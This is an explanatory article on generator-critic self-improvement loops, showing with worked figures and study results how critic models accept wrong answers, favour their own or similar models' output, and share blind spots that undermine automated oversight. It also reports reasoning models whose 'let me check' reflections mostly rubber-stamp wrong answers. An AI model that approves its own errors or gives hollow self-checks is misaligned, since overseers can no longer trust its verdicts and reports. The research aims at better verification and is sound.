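# When the critic shares the generator's blind spots: what self-improvement loops do to training data

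## How generators and critics produce training data together

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, to fit examples. Expert-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly have models write and check examples instead. In a self-improvement loop, a model or its successor trains on the model's own output after some automatic check. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines such loops as running without continuing human correction, with each round building on the results of the previous one.

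Every loop of this sort has a generator, which writes a candidate answer, essay or program, and a critic, which judges, filters or comments on it. Researchers also call the critic a verifier, judge, evaluator or reward model. It may be an ordinary program, a different language model, or the generator itself with a different prompt.

### The steps of a loop

A round starts with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, and the generator writes one or more drafts for each. The critic reads each draft, usually without a correct answer to compare it with, and returns a verdict, a score or a written criticism. The pipeline then either discards the drafts that did badly or has a model rewrite them using the criticism, sometimes several times. The developers collect the remaining drafts into a dataset and train the generator on it, which makes similar outputs more probable.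 The next round begins with the updated model.

A refinement loop can alternate criticism and revision many times without changing the generator's weights, so a mistake that the critic misses affects only the current output. A retraining loop also trains the generator on the results, so a missed mistake can change how it answers future questions. Many pipelines nest a refinement loop inside a retraining loop and train on the revised text.

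The simplest retraining loop is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model proposes candidates, an acceptance test keeps some of them, and the model trains on those (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026, *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*). The resulting dataset is the generator's usual output minus the rejected candidates. If the generator often makes a certain error and the critic never catches it, that error makes up a larger share of the dataset than it did of the original candidates.

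*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a variant in which a second, usually stronger model replaces every answer that the critic rejects. In the corrective loop, the generator trains only on these replacements. In the self-training loop, it also trains on its own accepted answers. When the critic accepts a wrong answer, the corrective loop leaves it out of the training set and so never corrects it, while the self-training loop trains the generator on it as if it were correct. In both designs, the training signal depends on the critic's verdict rather than on whether the answer was right, because the loop has no access to that information.

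Such a loop can still improve a model, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving the puzzle. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking brought larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

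Li and colleagues use information theory to show that a model trained only on samples from an older one can contain no more information about the task than the older one did. An outside signal, such as a proof checker's verdict or the result of running a program, can raise this limit, but only by the information it adds to what the model already has. The limit applies to information rather than accuracy, and a model may contain knowledge that its first drafts do not use. A critic of the same kind as the generator can help it use that knowledge, but cannot supply a fact that both lack.

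### The error rate among accepted answers

Three numbers describe one pass through the critic:

- q is the generator's error rate, the share of its candidates that are wrong.
- t is the share of right candidates that the critic accepts.
- β is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates that the critic accepts as right.

Right answers make up 1 − q of the candidates and the critic accepts a fraction t of them, so answers that are both right and accepted make up (1 − q)t of the total. Answers that are wrong and accepted make up qβ. The error rate in the accepted set is the wrong part divided by the whole:

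error rate among accepted items = qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)t)

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 drafts, 300 of them wrong, and the critic has t = 0.9 and β = 0.2. The critic accepts 630 of the 700 right drafts and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. The resulting dataset has 690 items, 60 of them wrong, so filtering lowers the error rate from 30% to 8.7% but also discards 70 right drafts.

The loop cannot detect the 60 errors on its own. If the same critic rechecks the accepted set and returns the same verdicts, the measured error is zero. The overall acceptance rate doesn't reveal the errors either. It is 69%, close to the true accuracy of 70%, only because the 70 wrongful rejections and 60 wrongful acceptances nearly cancel out.

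Adding a second critic helps if its mistakes differ from the first critic's. If it has the same t and β as the first but makes independent mistakes, it accepts 567 of the 630 right drafts and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, which lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 2.1% (12 of 579 items). If it instead returns the same verdict as the first critic on every draft, it removes nothing and the error rate stays at 8.7%. These two possible second critics would score identically when tested alone, because t and β don't measure which drafts a critic gets wrong.

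A critic multiplies the odds that an item is wrong by β/t, which is 2/9 here. An independent second critic multiplies them by 2/9 again, but a duplicate of the first leaves them unchanged.

### Trying again until a draft passes

Many pipelines do not give up on a prompt when the critic rejects a draft. They sample again until something passes. In the example, each attempt yields an accepted right draft with probability 0.63, an accepted wrong draft with probability 0.06, and a rejection with probability 0.31. The chance that the draft which finally passes is wrong is therefore

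0.06 × (1 + 0.31 + 0.31² + …) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 8.7%

This is the same figure as before. Persistence fills all 1,000 places in the dataset, and about 87 of the entries are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling holds for any number of attempts, and measured it on programming benchmarks. They used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) as the critic, and a far more thorough set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Lu and colleagues state the same limit, and checked it on 144 pairings of generator and critic with up to ten attempts per question.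 The formula predicted the measured gains better at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because it describes the long run.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same q, but real prompt sets mix easy and hard questions. If the generator is wrong 95% of the time on a question and the critic is unchanged, each attempt yields an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 and an accepted right one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so about 81% of the accepted answers to this question are wrong. A pipeline that makes one attempt per prompt would usually drop the question. One that retries until the critic accepts an answer would need about four attempts on average, and the accepted answer would probably be wrong.

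Errors therefore concentrate on the hard items, and resampling makes this worse. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In their fit, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The unit tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, about 16% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are wrong. If the pipeline resamples until every task has an accepted program, that share rises to 28%, because most of the added programs are for hard tasks, where 63% of accepted programs are wrong.

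A cap on attempts limits the damage, though it also leaves the dataset short of hard questions. In the same study, when the penalty for a false acceptance was four times the reward for a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same problem in datasets for training reasoning models, but they did not train a model to test this.

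Holding t and β fixed on the hard question was a simplification. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that critics accept a smaller share of right answers as problems get harder, while their rejection of wrong answers follows no predictable trend. This suggests that 81% is more likely too low than too high. Lowering t to 0.6 raises it to 86%.

### Why a critic accepts wrong answers

A high β can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

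Some critics are lenient and accept nearly everything, whoever wrote it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on school pupils' faulty programs. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Majority voting did not fix this, since a vote of all 14 still rejected only 19% of the invalid comments. A stricter standard can help a lenient critic, though it usually lowers t. In the same study, letting any four judges veto a comment raised the rejection of invalid comments to 31%, with little loss of valid ones.

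A critic may also miss errors because it lacks the skill to follow the problem, in which case the remedy is a more capable critic. *Variation in Verification* reports that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking them too, and that stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot. An unchanged critic may therefore fall behind as the generator improves. Rajput and colleagues make the same point, and they distinguish this capability gap from errors that the generator and critic share.

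The third cause is errors that the generator and critic share. If a generator misapplies a rule of tax law because its training data misstated the rule, a critic that learned from the same data will tend to accept the wrong answer for the same reason. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the generator tends to make and the critic tends to miss for a common reason. Lu and colleagues found some evidence of this across pairs of models. Critics accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when its solutions more closely resembled their own. This is only a correlation, and similar wording is a rough proxy for a shared misconception. A stricter standard or more skill of the same kind may not remove such an error, because the critic has to differ from the generator on the point in question to catch it.

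β is an average over all kinds of error, and the average can conceal a shared blind spot. Return to the 300 wrong drafts, and say that 240 contain slips in arithmetic, of which the critic accepts 5%, while 60 rest on a misread rule, of which it accepts 80%. It lets through 12 slips and 48 misreadings, 60 errors in all, so β is still 0.2. But the misread rule accounted for a fifth of the errors in the drafts and accounts for four fifths of those in the dataset. That matters for training. Li and colleagues point out that independent errors tend to cancel over many updates to the weights, whereas a systematic bias accumulates.

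A second critic with the same profile would also help less than expected. Even if its verdicts were independent of the first critic's among slips and among misreadings, it would accept about 39 of the 60 remaining errors, compared with 12 under full independence. Errors would make up 6.4% of the accepted set, and almost all of them would be misreadings.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method's theoretical reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working without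 contact, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each version ran on one million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong at limited numerical precision.

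Knight and Leveson offered two explanations that also apply to critics. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may catch individual faults and leave the shared ones, much as the critic in the example above filtered out the slips and kept the misreadings. They concluded that redundancy may help less than expected if failures were independent, but not that it is useless, and they warned that other applications might behave differently.

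AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419, so voting largely corrected mistakes made by only one program but not those the programs shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24%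 when all five came from the same model.

These experiments compare one author with another. A critic reads a finished draft, and noticing an error there may be easier than avoiding it while writing, so the experiments don't establish how much a generator's blind spots overlap with its critic's. That has to be measured for each pairing with an outside check, meaning evidence of correctness that does not depend on the critic, such as an answer key, a human rating, a working attack on a program or a formal proof. Without one, nobody can tell whether a loop is converging on what is correct or on whatever its critic accepts.

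## Do models accept their own mistakes more readily?

The own-error effect is the increase in the odds that a critic accepts a wrong answer because it produced that answer itself. A model that approves most of its own wrong answers may not show this effect, because it may approve wrong answers regardless of which model produced them, or its mistakes may convince any critic. Separating the effect from these two explanations requires several models that judge one another's errors as well as their own, and an answer key to identify the errors.

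*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, called VeriMap, on six vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). All six are small open models with roughly eight billion weights or fewer, and three specialise in medicine. The models answered questions from five sets of medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or which side of the body a finding is on.

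### Six models judge one another's errors

Each model first checked its own answers. It saw the image, the question and the proposed answer in a fresh context, without the conversation in which it had written the answer, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. On average the critics accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. The averages that Jin and colleagues report imply that they also accepted about 81% of the right ones. The ratio of these two rates, β/t, is about 0.87, so passing such a critic lowers the odds that an answer is wrong by only 13%.

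That could be plain leniency. To find out, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. All the answers were wrong, so every acceptance was a false acceptance. The prompt was the same throughout and did not reveal which model had written the answer.

They then fitted a logistic mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that predicts the odds of acceptance, meaning the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. On a logarithmic scale it has this form:

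log-odds of acceptance = critic + generator + dataset + own answer + random effects

The critic term measures how lenient each critic is, and the generator term measures how convincing each model's errors are to critics in general. The own-answer term applies only when the critic and generator are the same model, and it has a separate value for each critic. The random effects account for differences among individual questions and inputs, and for questions that are unusually hard for a particular critic.

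A simplified case with two models shows why all these terms are necessary. Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own errors and 50% of model B's. These rates alone don't show that A favours itself. If B also accepts 80% of A's errors and 50% of its own, A's errors are more convincing to both models. If B instead accepts 50% of A's errors and 80% of its own, each model favours itself.

All six critics showed an own-error effect. The table gives each critic's odds ratio, the factor by which its odds of accepting a wrong answer rise when it wrote that answer itself. The last two columns come from a smaller follow-up experiment.

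| Critic | Own wrong answers accepted | Own-error odds ratio (95% interval) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36 points | 10 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 6 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13 points | 14 points |
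| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18 points | 8 points |

Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability they describe. If a critic would accept another model's wrong answer 60% of the time, the odds of acceptance are 1.5. With the smallest ratio, 2.32, it would accept its own wrong answer 78% of the time, and with the largest, 8.53, 93% of the time.

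### Is it authorship, or the question?

An odds ratio doesn't explain why a critic accepts its own errors, but one possible reason is that models favour their own answers whether or not they are right. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, critics favoured their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 17.6 percentage points, and their own right answers over others' right answers by 10.5. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant for the six models together, but not for any single model after correction for multiple tests, and excluding Gemma-4 reduces it to 3.3 points. MedGemma has the largest odds ratio, yet it favoured its right answers about as much as its wrong ones. Much of the measured effect may therefore be a general preference for the model's own output, which raises t along with β.

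The choice of questions could also produce part of the effect. A critic's own errors all come from questions it got wrong. Other models' errors include many on questions the critic can answer, where it is more likely to notice a mistake. For example, a critic might accept 90% of wrong answers to questions it cannot answer and 40% of wrong answers to questions it can, regardless of which model wrote them. It would then accept 90% of its own errors and a smaller share of other models' errors without favouring itself. The random effect for each pairing of critic and question absorbs some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

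A stricter comparison uses answers to the same question. The earlier paper *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's, and found what looked like strong self-preference. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors and were better judges overall, but when their own answer was wrong, they chose it more often than weaker models did.

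In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran this experiment and three others with a control. Each judge chose between its own wrong answer and a better one, then between that better answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Results were consistent when the researchers used only wrong answers from other models that repeated the judge's own mistake. Some self-preference remained, notably in larger Qwen models and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points, although this figure rests on only 50 questions.

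Other evidence also suggests that authorship isn't why models accept their own mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) attributes a model's tendency to endorse its own errors to how plausible those errors seem to it. When shown wrong answers that it had not written, a model changed its answer in 75% of the hard cases, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of those where the wrong answer was unrelated to the question. A model's own wrong answers usually seem plausible to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no bias when four models decided whether to accept machine-verified corrections to their own drafts.

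For someone building a dataset, these findings mainly affect the choice of remedy. A wrong answer that the critic accepts enters the dataset whether the critic recognised its own style or could not solve the question. But in the second case, disguising which model wrote the answer will not help, and another model that fails on the same question may accept the same answer.

### Solving again and looking again

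Jin and colleagues tested whether critics miss errors because seeing a proposed answer sways them. They had each model solve the question again with its earlier answer hidden. In 79.0% of the cases where that answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a separate rescoring of 1,503 such cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Agreement between two attempts by these models is therefore poor evidence that either is correct.

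Another possible explanation is that the critics pay too little attention to the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and question type, then had the critics judge the answers again. The critics still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. They were using the image, since about a third of the acceptances disappeared, but they stopped accepting right answers almost as often as wrong ones. The test is imperfect because a very similar image may show the same finding. In a smaller experiment, marking the relevant region of the scan or cropping the image to it did not measurably improve the critics' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

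Critics judged more accurately when given a fact that settled the question. For 40 images with a box around some structure, they had to judge claims about whether the box's centre lay left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. They gave the right verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when told the coordinate that decided the matter, and 44% when told the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Because these small models still failed in more than 40% of attempts when told the deciding coordinate, some of VeriMap's false acceptances probably reflect a lack of skill.

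### The feedback loop and a same-model repair

VeriMap also includes a five-turn refinement loop. In each turn, a fresh critic judges the current answer, and the generator then sees the verdict and explanation and answers again. Across the five datasets, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted by the critic, while 1.5% to 5.9% ended up corrected. Average accuracy over all answers fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

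The prompt may have contributed to that fall. It called for a "corrected answer" even when the critic had just accepted the old one, which could lead a model to abandon a right answer. The experiment used a refinement loop, so it cannot show whether training on the accepted errors would reinforce them.

Jin and colleagues then built a repair, MirageCheck, that uses the same model for every step and no answer key. It rechecks only the answers that the ordinary critic has accepted:

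1. The model solves the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which produces a rival answer.
2. In the step called Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If one answer places fluid in the left lung and the other places it in the right, the question could be which side the fluid is on.
3. In Measure, a fresh copy of the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
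4. In Bind, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

The rival answer thus helps decide what to look for but does not count as a vote, which matters because a fresh attempt often repeats the original error.

MirageCheck lowered the false-acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8%, which is 14.6 points below the strongest competing method. In another comparison in the same paper, the margin was 19.4 points. However, MirageCheck also reduced the share of right answers accepted from about 81% to about 64%, and it needs around nine model calls per answer. Extra calls alone did not produce the same improvement. On a subset of questions, a majority vote of nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

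MirageCheck would have a modest effect on a dataset. If 59% of the generator's answers are wrong, as at the start of the loop, about 55% of the answers that ordinary self-checking accepts are wrong, compared with about 50% for MirageCheck. In the loop, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that a critic accepted at least once from 87.7% to 42.7%. Accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost where it had started, so MirageCheck prevented the decline but brought no real improvement.

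Still, the same weights produced both the bad verdicts and the better ones, so some of the false acceptances must have come from how the model checked rather than from information it couldn't extract from the image.

### Checking within and across model families

Broader studies are needed to tell whether the pattern extends beyond small models and medical images. Lu and colleagues worked only with text, on models of up to 72 billion weights. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families, or sets of related models of different sizes: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

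They measured the benefit of checking as verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − generator accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the gain is precision minus the generator's accuracy. If a generator is right 70% of the time and 91% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 21 points. The gain is a more useful measure than the critic's own accuracy, because a critic that accepts everything from a generator that is right 90% of the time is also 90% accurate, but its gain is zero. Ordinary self-checking in the medical example gains about 3 points and MirageCheck about 9.

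Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from their own model family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. Compared with models that solved fewer, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

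Among pairs of models from different families, the gain was also smaller when the models' solutions were more similar. The researchers measured similarity by turning each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaging how closely two models' embeddings matched on the same problems. They did this for 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. A different measure, based on the probability the critic assigns to the generator's text, showed the same trend.

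Lu and colleagues averaged over the available generators without adjusting for how good each one was, a weakness that VeriMap avoids. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose errors are easier to spot and whose accuracy has more room to rise. When it checks its own answers and is already right 95% of the time, its accuracy can rise by at most 5 points. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking may therefore come from checking weaker generators.

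The link with similarity is only a correlation. Two models may write alike because they have similar skill or training data. A direct test would vary how closely a critic resembles its generator while holding both models' ability constant.

### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the stage that follows initial training on text and here included training to reason. Post-training made the models much better at solving problems, especially Qwen3, whose accuracy rose by 35.4%. But when the models judged their own answers, they accepted more errors and their verifier gain fell. Their gain rose when they judged answers from other model families.

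The researchers suggest that a reasoning model has little to gain from a separate check because it already checks its work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A phrase of this kind shows only that a model wrote something that looks like a check, which may not have caught any errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that after reasoning models reached a first answer, more than 90% of their later reflections confirmed it, and mostly fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after the answer rescued only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by changing the formatting. The researchers also studied 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, another reasoning model, had failed to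 correct itself. They found that prompting for a fuller reflection, including the cause of the error and alternative strategies, could help.

This evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model may also catch mistakes before it writes a first answer. The explanation is also compatible with a blind spot. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognise, it tends to accept those that remain, so running the same check again would be like adding a duplicate critic. Reasoning training may therefore raise the false-acceptance rate by removing the easy errors, without making the model favour itself any more.

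Prompting a model to reason before it judges may not be enough to change this. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before a judgement made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but when Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent and the bias sometimes grew. Training is more promising. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained specifically to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. VeriMap and Lu and colleagues measured models without such training, so the rates they found are not a fixed limit on self-checking.

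### Self-checking on hard mathematics

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on harder material. The team collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from three of the leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong, including any that depended on an earlier mistake.

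As critics, GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, and Claude accepted 56%. Weaker models generally failed by accepting nearly everything; GPT-4.1, for instance, accepted 86%.

The self-checking results also depend on the generator. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but those errors were probably harder to see, since GPT-5 also missed them more often than its own or Claude's. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three critics to catch, including Claude itself. The experiment covered only three models and made no adjustment like VeriMap's, so it cannot show how much of Gemini's difficulty was specific to its own work. Gemini did favour its own correct steps, accepting 93% of them compared with 85% of GPT-5's.

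Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as grounds for some optimism, but it is a low standard. A critic that accepts every step is right as often as the generator was, so it would match the solving rate without catching any errors.

More thinking by the critic made a clearer difference. When gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was switched from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its score for recognising both right and wrong steps rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. A majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B was not meaningfully better than a single check.

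## How far a different model removes the shared errors

If a critic misses errors because it resembles the generator, the obvious remedy is a critic from another developer. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) offers theoretical support for this idea. It models a network of people and language models in which even a small chance that another member reviews a false claim lets true claims dominate. The remedy depends on whether models from different developers make different mistakes, and the cross-family gains in Lu and colleagues' study do not settle whether they do.

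### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

Raw agreement would be a misleading measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions if their mistakes are unrelated. Counting only the questions both models get wrong removes this effect.

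The first leaderboard, from the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. If models picked wrong options at random, two models would choose the same one on 12.7% of the questions both got wrong, but the average pair did so on 42.3%. The second, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 questions with four options. There the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

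Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate what makes two models agree when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different architectures agreed on 39.8% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Changing both the developer and the architecture therefore lowers agreement from about 54% to 40%, which removes roughly a third of the excess over chance. On HELM, where the regression had no data on architecture, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, less than a tenth of the excess.

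Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where more accurate models made more similar mistakes. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of questions they both got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer was about 14 percentage points higher.

### How shared errors inflate a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the answer key to judge other models. Each judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and to underestimate that of stronger ones.

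Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, a weaker generator answers 60 correctly, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. Both are right on 55 questions, only the judge is right on 25, only the generator is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong choices are unrelated, they match on about 5 of those 15, and the judge gives the generator a score of 60, which happens to equal its true score. If they match on 60% of the 15, as the average pair did on HELM, the score rises to 64. The judge then accepts 9 of the generator's 40 wrong answers instead of 5, so β rises from 12.5% to 22.5%.

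A stronger generator loses more than it gains from such a judge, because the judge rejects every right answer when its own answer is wrong. Filtering with this judge would discard the answers that the judge's developer could learn the most from.

### Similar models as judges and teachers

Those judges only compared answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written solutions. They first measured how alike two models are with a score called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

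CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models assign average probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the right option, and every question has k options, then

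chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.653, so an observed agreement of 0.75 gives a CAPA of 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models are no more alike than unrelated ones. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA adjusts for accuracy, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for how confident each model is.

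Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

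Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a larger model trains on a small model's labels and can end up more accurate than its teacher. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when they differed more from their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain was new knowledge. The teacher got some questions right that the student missed even after training on the true answers. When trained on the teacher's labels instead, the student got 42% of these right. A different model can therefore improve training data as well as scores. However, the largest student had only nine billion weights, and the link between difference and gain is only a correlation.

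A judge may also favour a model trained on the output of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 write answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student model on each set. The three original models then judged the students' answers in pairs. The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average that student receives from the two judges in the comparison.

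For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the data generators, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series in the same family. The pair GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect, even when each model judged students trained on its own data.

Much of this leakage comes from the judge favouring a familiar style rather than from shared errors. It was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. In a follow-up experiment, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Using a less closely related judge is a reasonable way to reduce this bias, but it helps less with mistakes that many model families make.

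### Faulty labels and tempting options

Two models can appear to share an error when both are right and the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes such faults in tests for judges. In some items, the answer marked as better is so brief that a detailed answer with a deliberate flaw may still be better.

Multiple-choice questions also limit how a model can be wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoided this by asking 15 open models for rough numerical estimates. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After they removed that trend, different models' errors on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Errors were not measurably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. Faulty labels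 were not the main cause of the correlation. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

Kim and colleagues found similar overlap when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different developers correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. These ratings are subjective, so the models may have shared a reasonable opinion that the human raters didn't hold.

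Different models may also make the same error because a question has one wrong option that attracts almost everyone. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that, in reading tests, the wrong answer models chose most often was also the most popular wrong answer among people on 53.9% of questions, compared with 34.9% by chance.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models shared wrong answers, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and corrected for this. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, by about 14% of the maximum possible excess. The excess was 17% for pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar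 patterns and 9% for pairs whose writing differed most. Some of it may come from questions that are hard for every model, because the correction does not adjust for difficulty.

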